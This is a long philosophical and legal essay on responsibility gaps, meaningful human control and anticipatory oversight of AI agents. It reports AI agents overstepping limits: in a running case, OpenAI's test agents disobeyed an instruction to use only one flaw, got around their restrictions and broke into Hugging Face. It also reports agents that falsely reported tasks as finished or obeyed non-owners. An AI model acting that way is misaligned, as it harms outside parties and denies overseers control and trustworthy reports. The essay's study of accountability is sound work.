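Others extend the argument to AI agents. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), it is hard to blame any one person for what an agent does because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over it. But complete control is a demanding standard, since a driver on an icy road lacks it too. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes "proxy gaps", which arise when an agent represents a user who does not understand how it produces its output and has little influence over it.

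*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a harder case, in which an agent has no human operator, so nobody is currently running it whose foresight or control we could assess. The paper proposes finding ways to hold accountable either the AI itself or an associated party, such as its owner if it has one.

### Matthias's argument and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI made and operated the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so Matthias's claims about makers and operators both apply to it. His claim that makers cannot predict particular actions holds up fairly well, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected this attack.

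But what staff had seen since May made further trouble of this kind much easier to expect. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may know, for example, that 97% of its lifts work almost perfectly, but he says that such statistics do not guarantee against errors and so do not help us assign responsibility. That conclusion does not follow, because we would blame someone who stored fireworks beside a stove for the resulting fire, even though they could not predict when it would start.

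The third premise, that the operator could neither predict nor supervise the machine, is the weakest here. Unlike the vehicle on Mars, the agents were running a test that OpenAI could stop, and on 27 June the on-call staff advised against stopping it. No person could have read everything that tens of thousands of agents wrote, but OpenAI already had AI monitors that it was not using on these tests.

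Matthias's argument would have been stronger if the harm had come earlier. If the first agent to leave a note for others, on 12 May, had broken into another company the same day, OpenAI might have been able to say that it had no warning and no time to intervene. By July, however, it had received several warnings.

Danaher's retribution gap fits the case better. Different groups of staff each knew only part of what was going on. Some may have been careless, but OpenAI has disclosed nothing to show that any of them was reckless or grossly negligent. It is therefore possible that the company should have prevented the break-in and that no individual deserves punishment for it.

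## The view that someone can always be made to answer

Opponents of the responsibility gap think Matthias and Sparrow demand too much control before holding anyone responsible. Nobody fully controls what follows from their actions, and we still blame people for the results. Some of these opponents think we can nearly always find somebody to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, while others think sometimes nobody is to blame and this is no great loss. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people can owe the victims an answer even when they have done nothing wrong.

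### Blame for taking the risk

Suppose a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car at that moment, but most of us would still hold them responsible, because they knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, uses this example to argue that a loss of control does not remove responsibility, which depends on whether a person helped cause the harm, made their own decision, and knew or should have known what might happen.

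The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to someone who uses a self-driving car. Neither can know when an accident will happen or whom it will harm. But killing civilians and hitting cyclists are familiar failures of these machines, and anyone who uses one has a duty to find out about such dangers. The chapter accepts that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

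But knowing that something might go wrong cannot be enough for blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, give the example of a traveller who knows that criminals sometimes rob tourists, takes sensible precautions, and gets mugged anyway. The traveller is not responsible for the mugging. Ordinary drivers are a better example, because the traveller endangers nobody else and the mugger is plainly to blame. All drivers know that they might kill someone, but we do not blame careful drivers who do so through bad luck. The epileptic driver must therefore be to blame because the risk was too high or the journey was not worth it. So the argument needs a standard for how much risk is reasonable, and a firm that met the standard would not be to blame.

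Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke prefer to settle who is responsible before the machine does anything. In their view, society lets people act freely only because they can respect other people's rights and face blame when they violate them. A machine can do neither, so it has no right of its own to act freely. Its user lends it their right and remains responsible for what it does. This view fits the case of OpenAI, which both made and used the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The view is harsher on the owner of a self-driving car, who would take the blame for a software fault that only the manufacturer could have found.

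Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, applied the argument about risk to OpenAI within days of its first announcement. KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* quotes him as saying, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." He also said that the AI had followed specific instructions. This was partly wrong, because the agents disobeyed OpenAI's instruction to use only the specified flaw. His main point still holds, because safeguards exist partly for agents that disobey.

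### More than one kind of blame

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2020) argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology, partly because responsibility takes several forms. We may judge what someone's conduct reveals about their character, ask them to defend their judgement, or resent and punish them for disregarding other people.

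Suppose a hospital manager buys a diagnostic system after barely glancing at its test results, and it harms a patient through an error that no test would have revealed. It seems unfair to punish her for the error. But we can still think less of her for being careless and ask why she thought a glance was enough.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish several forms of responsibility, but they conclude that filling one gap can leave others open. Their argument seems stronger. If the patient's family want somebody punished, thinking poorly of the manager's habits does not meet that demand. Tigard's approach makes it likely that someone is responsible in some sense, but not necessarily in the sense the victims want. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think that people primarily want someone to blame, and that adding more distinctions may only confuse matters.

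Tigard has suggested elsewhere that machines themselves should face consequences for harmful behaviour, and might one day learn from them. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that nothing suggests machines are moral agents now or will be in the foreseeable future. Retraining a faulty agent makes sense in any case, but it leaves victims with nobody to talk to.

### Accidents and tolerable risk

Perhaps a lack of blame should bother us less. Sebastian Köhler compares using autonomous machines to using trained dogs, and thinks we can treat the hard cases as accidents. Peter Königs doubts that anyone has shown when responsibility gaps occur, or why they would matter morally if they did.

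Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp offer a test for when harm is an accident. No technology is free of risk, so society has to tolerate some. If a machine's risk is low enough, the harm it occasionally causes is an accident for which nobody deserves blame. If the risk is too high, the machine is not under good enough control, which they call a control gap. Veluwenkamp later proposed, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

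Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply with the example of an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average. If this employee wrongs somebody, their good record does not make the wrong an accident. The comparison is not quite fair, because the employee is a moral agent and the machine is not. But a good overall record can still include harm caused by negligence. A company's delivery robots might be safer on average than human couriers even if the company had ignored a report of bad brakes on one of them. If that robot then ran someone over, few people would call it an accident.

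One reason to want someone to blame is that blame may prevent further harm and show that the victim mattered. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that a programmer can often stop the harm from happening again by fixing the system, and that a funeral can honour a dead soldier without anyone being punished. Both replies are true but incomplete, because somebody has to care enough to fix the system, and a funeral does not tell the soldier's family why he died.

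### Responsibility through command

Johannes Himmelreich argues that people can be responsible for harm because they were in command. The case for a responsibility gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Himmelreich rejects this assumption because, even if a commander can't steer the weapon's choices, whether it attacks anyone still depends on whether the commander sends it out.

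The handbook chapter similarly argues that Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers counts against his own view, since we blame the officer who armed the child for the killings that follow. But the chapter also describes a soldier who orders a drone to fire at a man whom the drone has misidentified because of a manufacturing defect. Most people would probably think this soldier less responsible than one who shot the wrong man with a pistol. So people in command may keep some responsibility while a good part of it passes to whoever supplied the machine.

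Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, apply this kind of reasoning to OpenAI's management. They want investigators to start with the company's decisions, because starting with its models' strange behaviour would help the company present the attack as unforeseeable. Their list includes decisions made after the attack. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were involved, but did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

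Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they say that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions. Nobody at Truthful AI decided that a model trained on insecure code should praise the Nazis. But the case against OpenAI's managers does not depend on such a strong claim. Officers are often responsible for what their soldiers do, even though soldiers make their own decisions.

### Strict moral answerability

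The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame the driver for the death, but we would be appalled if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks this is because the driver is morally answerable for the death, meaning that others can properly ask him to give his reasons for acting as he did. In Kiener's view, two conditions are enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

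1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver meets both, because everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. Kiener calls this answerability strict because it does not depend on fault. The driver is answerable even though he took every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen the accident.

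The child's parents may therefore demand an answer. The driver has to acknowledge his part, give his account of what happened, describe the care he took, and assure them that he respects other people's rights. Sometimes an apology is enough. The parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know the facts. The answer can be short and non-technical, so a person can answer for an AI system whose workings nobody fully understands.

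Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but cannot, that reason persists as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver likewise had reasons to protect the child, and once he has failed, the next best thing includes answering to the parents. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. He offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from people like the driver, though one could also say that the driver owes the parents ordinary decency and is not responsible for anything.

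David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. He thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the driver had none because he could not have known that the child would be there. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener replies that the driver had an opportunity before he set off. He could check his brakes and get enough sleep then, and the reason for doing so was to protect people like the child.

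*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends this reply to AI agents. Its main example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, far too many for her to check. By repeatedly declining meetings, the agent gradually cuts a student off from supervision. She did not foresee this, but she set the agent's rules and could inspect and revise them. She is answerable because she had this earlier chance to take precautions. The student has standing to demand an answer because protecting students is part of the head's role.

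She can answer in several ways. She might justify what happened by showing that the agent was right to put more urgent work first. She might offer an excuse, admitting that her rules should have treated supervision differently but explaining why she could not reasonably have known this. She might also deny that the agent caused the harm, or that her role required her to prevent harm of that kind. If she can neither justify nor excuse what happened, she may be to blame.

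Answerability differs from guilt, which depends on fault. Proof that a person took proper care clears her of guilt, but she still has to answer, because giving that proof is part of answering. Compensation is separate from both, since an insurer can pay a victim without anyone explaining anything. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay.

If Kiener is right, AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He imagines a self-driving car whose software, designed by Carol, speeds up when it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. The car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it, and so may be the testers, the designers of the warning system and many others. He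 denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof of a gap assumes that shares of responsibility must add up to a fixed whole, so it does not affect his view.

### Objections to answerability

An answer may not satisfy the victims. A driver loses nothing by saying that he did his best, and Danaher's evidence suggests that people who suffer harm want a wrongdoer punished. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, those who think there is a gap have to explain why we would still need blame. He does not rule blame out, but thinks it should depend on what we learn from the answers.

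That is persuasive when nobody was at fault, but less so for companies, which can publish a great deal without explaining themselves. OpenAI's technical report is more than 30 pages long, but it has only one sentence on the advice not to stop the evaluation on 27 June, and gives no reasons for it. By Kiener's definition, this is not yet an answer. Answerability is therefore more demanding than it looks, but only if somebody can insist on a proper answer.

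Answerability may also fall on whoever is nearest, because in practice the person at the wheel or on shift is the easiest to find. Kiener himself recognises that we cannot hold everyone answerable when so many people contributed, but that it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Baum and colleagues think this is a manageable problem of deciding whom to ask and in what order. Kiener suggests that we might first ask those who contributed most, though he notes that any ranking depends on which theory of causation one accepts.

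Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose another solution, in which a senior commander volunteers in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this a form of scapegoating. They also point out that it would not work for self-driving cars, because their users hold no high office that could justify the burden.

Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch think that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, much as they can bind themselves by making a promise. Kiener (2025) develops the idea in a book. The usual objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener answers that people who volunteer were already answerable, along with many others, and that stepping forward makes it fair to single them out. Declaring responsibility can make someone answerable, but it cannot make them guilty. A general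 can agree to take the punishment for a massacre, but agreeing does not make the general deserve it.

### The on-call responder of 27 June

Suppose the 27 June advice to let the evaluation continue came from a single responder who knew about the message board and the agents' movement through the network. OpenAI has not said whether the on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation themselves.

If the responder is to blame for taking a risk, it is for letting the test continue after seeing the agents break out of their limits. They could be to blame without having foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, because further intrusions of some kind were likely enough. Whether they are to blame depends on whether a careful responder would have advised stopping the test. Tigard's approach allows for a milder response than full blame. We might criticise the responder's judgement without being angry if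 they honestly took the alert for the normal noise of a hacking test, but we would think much worse of them if they saw the danger and could not be bothered to act.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's test suggests that the responder was not responsible. The break-in was hardly an accident within tolerable risk, since agents whose reasoning no one monitored had already got around their restrictions. But this was a failure of control, and nothing suggests that the responder designed the controls. Himmelreich's argument suggests that the people with authority over the evaluations were responsible, including whoever approved the restart on 7 July. It would apply to the responder only if their advice was in practice the decision.

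Kiener's account seems to apply to the responder whether or not they were at fault, but it faces two difficulties, one of which is causation. Other staff took the software service offline on 5 July, and the agents found a new way out after the evaluations restarted. The responder might have prevented the break-in by stopping the test and making sure that senior staff knew about the message board. Their contribution would then be largely an omission, and Kiener sets aside the problems that omissions raise. Baum and colleagues do not resolve this either, because their account covers only a single person supervising agents and excludes cases where the supervisor is an institution.

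The other difficulty is whether the responder had a duty to anyone outside OpenAI. They could not convincingly say that their job was only to protect OpenAI's network, because OpenAI isolated its hacking tests partly to protect everyone outside. So they may well owe Hugging Face an explanation of why they thought the test could go on, even if they deserve no blame. OpenAI has kept its staff anonymous, which protects them from becoming scapegoats, but it could publish their reasons without their names.

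## The view that human control can be designed in

Matthias and his critics mostly argue about whom to blame once a machine has caused harm. Other philosophers, working with engineers, want to prevent responsibility gaps. They think the gaps are real but avoidable, because they come from the way people design machines and organisations. Their standard is meaningful human control, which requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that at least one person be fit to answer for what it does. Assigning someone to supervise the machine does not meet this standard if that person cannot understand it or change what it does.

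### Weapons and the origin of the phrase

The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, welcomed this promise in a policy paper the following month but complained that the government had not defined human control. The Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that letting an unmanned aircraft attack based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and could be legal. Someone would still have chosen the aircraft's mission and set some of its limits, so a government could claim that even this weapon was under human control.

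Article 36 wanted the people planning and launching each individual attack to know about the target area, why the system suggested the target, and what the weapon would do there. It also wanted a person to have to take a deliberate step to start the attack, and those responsible to be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer's instructions.

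Many governments took up the phrase "meaningful human control", and Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) suggest why in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*. Non-specialists could understand the phrase, it allowed some autonomy in weapons as long as people kept control, and negotiators could use it without defining autonomy. They also acknowledge that its exact meaning is still open, which probably made it easier to agree on. Governments were still endorsing human control without defining it in 2026. That November, the UK Prime Minister's Office called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

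### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing definition. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if the process behind their decisions responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go outside and help an injured person but be unable to leave the house, so his decisions do not respond to reasons in the way control requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people make and carry out decisions, and set two conditions it must meet.

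The tracking condition requires the system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and machinery separate the people from the effects. The test is whether the system would behave differently if those reasons were different.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the test with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to tell them from huskies against many backgrounds. A good record is therefore not enough to pass the test, because the system may have succeeded for a reason that will not hold next time.

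To be under human control, a weapon has to respond to both the facts and its commander's reasons. If there were children at the target, it would have to detect them and change its behaviour because the commander has a reason not to kill children. Engineers can test for this by varying the situation and watching what the weapon does, but they can try only some of the variations and may miss the one that matters, such as a hidden trigger.

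Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that the condition applies to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, so the machine does not have to respond to the reasons by itself. People can do some of the responding. Engineers can also change the machine's surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it has its own lane.

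This makes tracking easier to achieve, but it also means an organisation can fail the condition because of how its staff act. OpenAI isolated its agents partly to protect outsiders, but neither the agents nor the staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June responded to that reason as they should have.

The tracing condition is about people's understanding. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet both of these requirements:

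1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately blame them or otherwise hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink. With complex machines, we may trace it back to someone other than the operator. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check before a flight that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he cannot reasonably make that check, responsibility may lie with the designers, who had a duty to make the check possible.

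The same person has to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that its use is the army's responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but, because they were poorly trained, overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, but nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that this is a responsibility gap. They propose better training and clearer roles, which would help prevent accidents as well as settle who answers for them.

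Whether someone meets the first requirement depends on what "in a position to understand" means. The leaders at OpenAI who did not know about the agents' message board could presumably have found out by asking their staff. If that is enough, they met the requirement, but so would almost any manager with well-informed employees. A stricter reading would require the organisation to bring the information to its leaders, which seems closer to the requirement's purpose.

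A system can meet both conditions and still behave badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants and she understands what she is doing, so it is under meaningful human control, which is why she is guilty.

### Whose reasons count

The definition of tracking leaves open whose reasons the system should follow. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Herman Veluwenkamp argues that they must be normative reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action whether or not they motivate anyone. But many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think everyone has the same normative reasons, which are to make the world better. If they are right, a system that follows those reasons is no more under one person's control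 than another's, so we cannot use tracking to identify who is responsible.

Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons come with a role. A supervisor, unlike a stranger, has a reason to make time for her students, so a system that responds to that reason is responding to hers in particular. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody has such a role.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, notes that the theory still gives engineers too little explicit guidance, and that people have tried to apply it in different ways. Some proposals for weapons confine the system to a fixed set of conditions, some require a human decision at every critical moment, and others require constant supervision. Researchers on automated driving have devised a score for how well a driving system meets the tracing condition. The score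 makes designs easier to compare, but someone still has to decide how high a score is enough.

### The car that brakes well

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to classify the reasons that a system might need to track. They begin with a standard model that divides driving into planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres, and operating the car. On one reading of this model, a person controls an automated car as long as it follows their general plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this condition is too weak, because the person may have no idea how the car turns the plan into movements.

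They place reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. Proximal reasons concern the immediate action, such as braking for the pedestrian ahead. Distal reasons are broader and further away in time, such as a person's plans and values or a society's traffic norms.

A car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons while ignoring distal ones. In the example that Baum and colleagues take from this work, the car slows, merges and gives way correctly, but does not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. It might take a fast but dangerous road, for example. An inspector who examined each manoeuvre separately would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the trip as a whole.

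Considering distal reasons also draws attention to people who were not at the scene of an accident. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode, with an operator on board, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The legal process concentrated on the operator, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the car's behaviour also depended on Uber's plan to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and on Arizona's wish to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the state deserve some of the blame and owe the victim's family an explanation.

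### What an overseer needs

The two conditions apply to whole systems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask more narrowly what the person assigned to oversee a system needs to reduce its risks. They give four conditions, all of which the person must meet.

- **Causal power** is the ability to change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer no power, however reassuring it looks.
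- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Somebody watching a fleet of driverless cars may find the work so dull that their mind inevitably wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** are intentions that suit the role. The overseer must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist overseeing a university's admissions software might have all the power and knowledge needed to correct it, and use them to make it worse.

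According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible for reducing the risk and intends to do so. If a firm appoints an overseer mainly to have somebody to blame, but gives them too little power or information to prevent harm, it also gives them a good excuse. People seem to sense this. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash.

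Measures that help with one condition can damage another. Overseers who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report only when they overrule the system, they may stop overruling it. A personnel manager who must both check hiring software for unfairness and invite only the best candidates may face conflicting duties. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), suggest making the job stimulating and giving overseers some autonomy, which should help with attention and motivation. They concede that good job design may not stop someone with bad intentions.

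How much power and knowledge a human overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may need only the freedom to ignore the software's advice. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the thresholds open, which is reasonable for a general definition but leaves regulators and firms to work out most of what is sufficient in each setting.

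### Why oversight should start before the agent acts

An overseer who meets all four conditions still needs a suitable moment to exercise oversight. Baum and colleagues think agents often do not provide one. If the research head in their main example approves every action her agent takes with her messages, there is little point in having it. If she looks only at overall patterns afterwards, the harm may already have happened, and the patterns may be too coarse to reveal it.

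Actions that are each sensible can still add up to a bad pattern. The agent declines one meeting because the time is taken and another because the topic is marginal. Students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, so the times they want are often already taken by journalists and collaborators. After a week the agent has turned away a disproportionate number of students, which their supervisor would never have chosen. Similarly, it may have a good reason each time it sends someone an unpublished manuscript, but after half a dozen messages, confidential work has spread much further than she would allow.

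Managers have long faced a similar problem with people. The management writer Peter Drucker advised them to set goals and limits in advance and judge the results afterwards, without interfering in between. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise automated machines, divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the outcome. Monitoring is the hardest part to keep doing well, because attention drifts. Baum and colleagues therefore put most of the supervisor's effort into the work before and after the action.

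Human assistants, however, have learned what matters in a research group without being told all of it, and their manager can ask whether they see why a student's request is urgent. An AI agent lacks this professional background, and talking to it may not reliably change how it behaves. Its supervisor therefore has to write down much of what she could leave unsaid with a person.

### The normative agenda

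Baum and colleagues call this written guidance a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which the research head might fill in as follows:

- **Purposes** state what the agent should pursue and what comes first when its aims conflict. It should save her time, but not at the expense of her students.
- **Authorisation boundaries** state what it may and may not do. It may decline a request for an interview, but it may not send anyone an unpublished manuscript without asking her.
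- **Considerations** are the values and commitments that should guide it when no specific rule settles the case. She might explain that students depend on her for regular supervision and often cannot plan far ahead.
- **Escalation triggers** state when it must hand a decision back to her. It might do so when it is uncertain, when a case is new or the stakes are high, or when it has declined several requests from the same group.

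Escalation triggers combine anticipatory and reactive oversight. The research head still intervenes while the agent is working, but only at points she chose beforehand.

Her roles already supply much of the content of her agenda. As a supervisor she should make time for students, and as an employee she has to follow her institution's rules on confidentiality. Roles can also conflict, for example when a student needs her urgently on the day she owes a report to a funder. She may not realise until this happens that she has to settle such conflicts in her agenda.

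Most entries also have exceptions. The agent may normally turn away journalists, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the exceptions in advance, so they want the agenda to contain reasons as well as rules.

An agenda works only if something makes the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda. They can also build limits into its decision process, for example by blocking some of its tools. Developers or the user's organisation can put barriers around the agent, such as restricted network access and monitors that stop it when something looks wrong. Baum and colleagues expect a working system to combine all of these.

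### A cycle of specification, action and inspection

The research head writes the agenda in the specification phase and may try out a draft on a simulated agent. The agent works in the action phase. In the inspection phase, she reviews what it did across many messages and compares this with what she wanted. She then revises the agenda, and the cycle begins again. Some rounds may take a few hours, but a broader review may come only when her job changes.

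Inspection is partly a way for her to find out what she thinks. She may have thought it too obvious to write down that supervision comes before interviews, and may notice the omission only when she sees whom the agent has turned away. She may also find cases that the agenda did not settle. Other people can object too, such as a student who thinks she has set the wrong priorities.

To support all this, the software must let her express reasons with exceptions, keep records that a busy person can read, and apply her revisions promptly. If the developer had to retrain the model for each change, the agent would keep turning students away in the meantime.

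The cycle can fail in four ways, and the table applies each of them to the neglected student.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How it could harm the student | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The research head never stated that supervision has priority | The research head |
| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into a form that the agent can use | She stated the priority, but the software reduced it to a rule about meetings already in her calendar | The developer |
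| Compliance | The agent does not act on the agenda | The agent received the priority correctly and declined the student's requests anyway | The developer |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's conduct with the agenda | The pattern was in the records, but nobody noticed it | The research head if she did not look; the developer if the records were unreadable |

The student's experience is the same in every row, so she cannot tell from the harm alone whom to ask. To find out, someone would need the agenda as the research head wrote it, the version that reached the agent, and a record of what the agent did. It may be hard to distinguish a failure of translation from a failure of compliance in a model whose workings nobody can read. The distinction matters for repairing the system but not for deciding who is accountable, since the developer is responsible for both.

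These categories do not always leave one person responsible. An agenda might be careless and the software faulty at the same time. The research head may also have to answer to the student even when nothing failed, since strict moral answerability does not depend on fault.

### Rules for behaviour nobody imagined

A broad rule can forbid acts that its author never imagined, which weakens the objection that nobody can write rules for something they have not thought of. OpenAI's instruction to use only the specified flaw ruled out the break-in at Hugging Face, even if nobody at the company had pictured one, but it did not prevent the break-in. In Baum and colleagues' terms, this resembles a compliance failure, although their account does not extend to institutions like OpenAI.

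Cases that no rule covers are harder. Baum and colleagues reply that the agenda contains reasons that can apply to new situations, that escalation triggers send unfamiliar cases to a person, and that each inspection improves the next version.

The reply about reasons depends on the agent noticing when a reason applies. If the research head writes that students depend on her, a good assistant would infer that it should not leave their draft chapters unanswered either. But Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models handled ready-made moral scenarios well but struggled to pick out morally relevant details from a lot of other material. Handling a week of professional correspondence is much more like the second task, though newer models may be better at it.

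Escalation triggers should work best for events that look strange. Each declined meeting looked like an ordinary decision. A trigger could count how many requests the agent declines from each group, but it would reveal this pattern only if someone had first thought to count students as a group.

Learning from inspection works well when early mistakes are small and reversible. A student who misses one meeting can usually have another, but nobody can recall a confidential manuscript once it has spread. Testing a draft agenda in simulation would catch some of these mistakes beforehand. For the rest, safety depends on limiting what the agent can do, because the worst mistakes may happen before the first inspection.

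The method also leaves much to luck. Two equally careful people might write different agendas, and only one agenda might cover the case that comes up. Baum and colleagues accept this, but reply that both people would be equally answerable for harm that their role required them to guard against.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that meaningful human control may be impossible for machines in surroundings they cannot interpret, such as today's battlefields. They think the same may be true of learning systems that can reprogram themselves in ways that no longer demonstrably follow anyone's reasons. For those systems, their view is fairly close to Matthias's.

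### The illusion of control

Anticipatory oversight produces a lot of paperwork: agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions. A firm could have all of these without controlling its agents. It might copy a standard agenda, have someone sign the inspection record each month, and cite the file as proof of oversight after an accident. Baum and colleagues take this danger seriously, and cite Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions that the person did not really control.

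They offer three ways to detect the pretence. A real agenda includes reasons and states what its author has not yet decided, unlike a compliance checklist. A real inspection examines the agent's conduct over many actions, not just whether records exist. The person in charge also remains answerable to anyone the agent harms, even after completing the forms.

Baum and colleagues admit that none of this prevents the illusion. It only makes the illusion easier to recognise for someone who looks. The student in their example would need access to the records, a recognised right to complain, and enough time and support to use it. The research head needs time too, because an inspection squeezed in between other duties could easily become a formality. Her employer may also restrict what she can put in the agenda, in which case the employer holds some of the control she appears to have.

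Present agents may also be unable to meet the method's demands. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers probed working agents for weaknesses and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners or disclosed sensitive information. Others reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which is especially worrying because inspection relies partly on the agent's reports. An inspector would at least need records that the agent cannot write itself.

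Baum and colleagues conclude that current systems probably do not meet their requirements. They think that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it, firms should wait before using them. For now, then, they would agree with Sparrow that some machines should not be used. Their objection would no longer apply if engineers built agents that people could properly oversee, whereas Sparrow's would apply for as long as nobody could be responsible for what a weapon chose to do.

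## The view that existing law is enough

Baum and colleagues want firms to hold back agents that nobody can properly oversee. Many firms use such agents anyway, so courts have to decide who is liable for the harm. Some lawyers think courts can do this with existing law. In their view, a system's autonomy does not change whom a victim can sue, because the companies that built and used it can still be sued and the system itself cannot. They reject "the machine did it by itself" as an excuse, though they do not claim that every victim should win.

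### Whose act was it?

In law, attributing conduct means treating what one person or thing did as someone else's act. The simplest way to do this with software is to treat it as the user's tool. If a builder drives a digger through a neighbour's wall, the builder knocked down the wall. By the same reasoning, OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, using agents as its tools. Matthias would object that the builder steers the digger, whereas nobody at OpenAI steered the agents. That is a good objection to blaming OpenAI, but a weaker one to treating the break-in as OpenAI's act, since the company started the agents, kept them running and could have stopped them.

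Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent's promises bind a business if the business authorised them (actual authority), or if the business's own behaviour led an outsider to reasonably believe it had (apparent authority). Suppose a hotel puts an AI booking agent on its website and tells it never to offer more than 10% off, but the agent offers 30% to a guest who doesn't know about the limit. If a human clerk had made the offer, the hotel would probably have to honour it, and it is hard to see why the guest should do worse because the offer came from software. A 99% discount would be different, because no reasonable guest would believe the hotel had authorised it.

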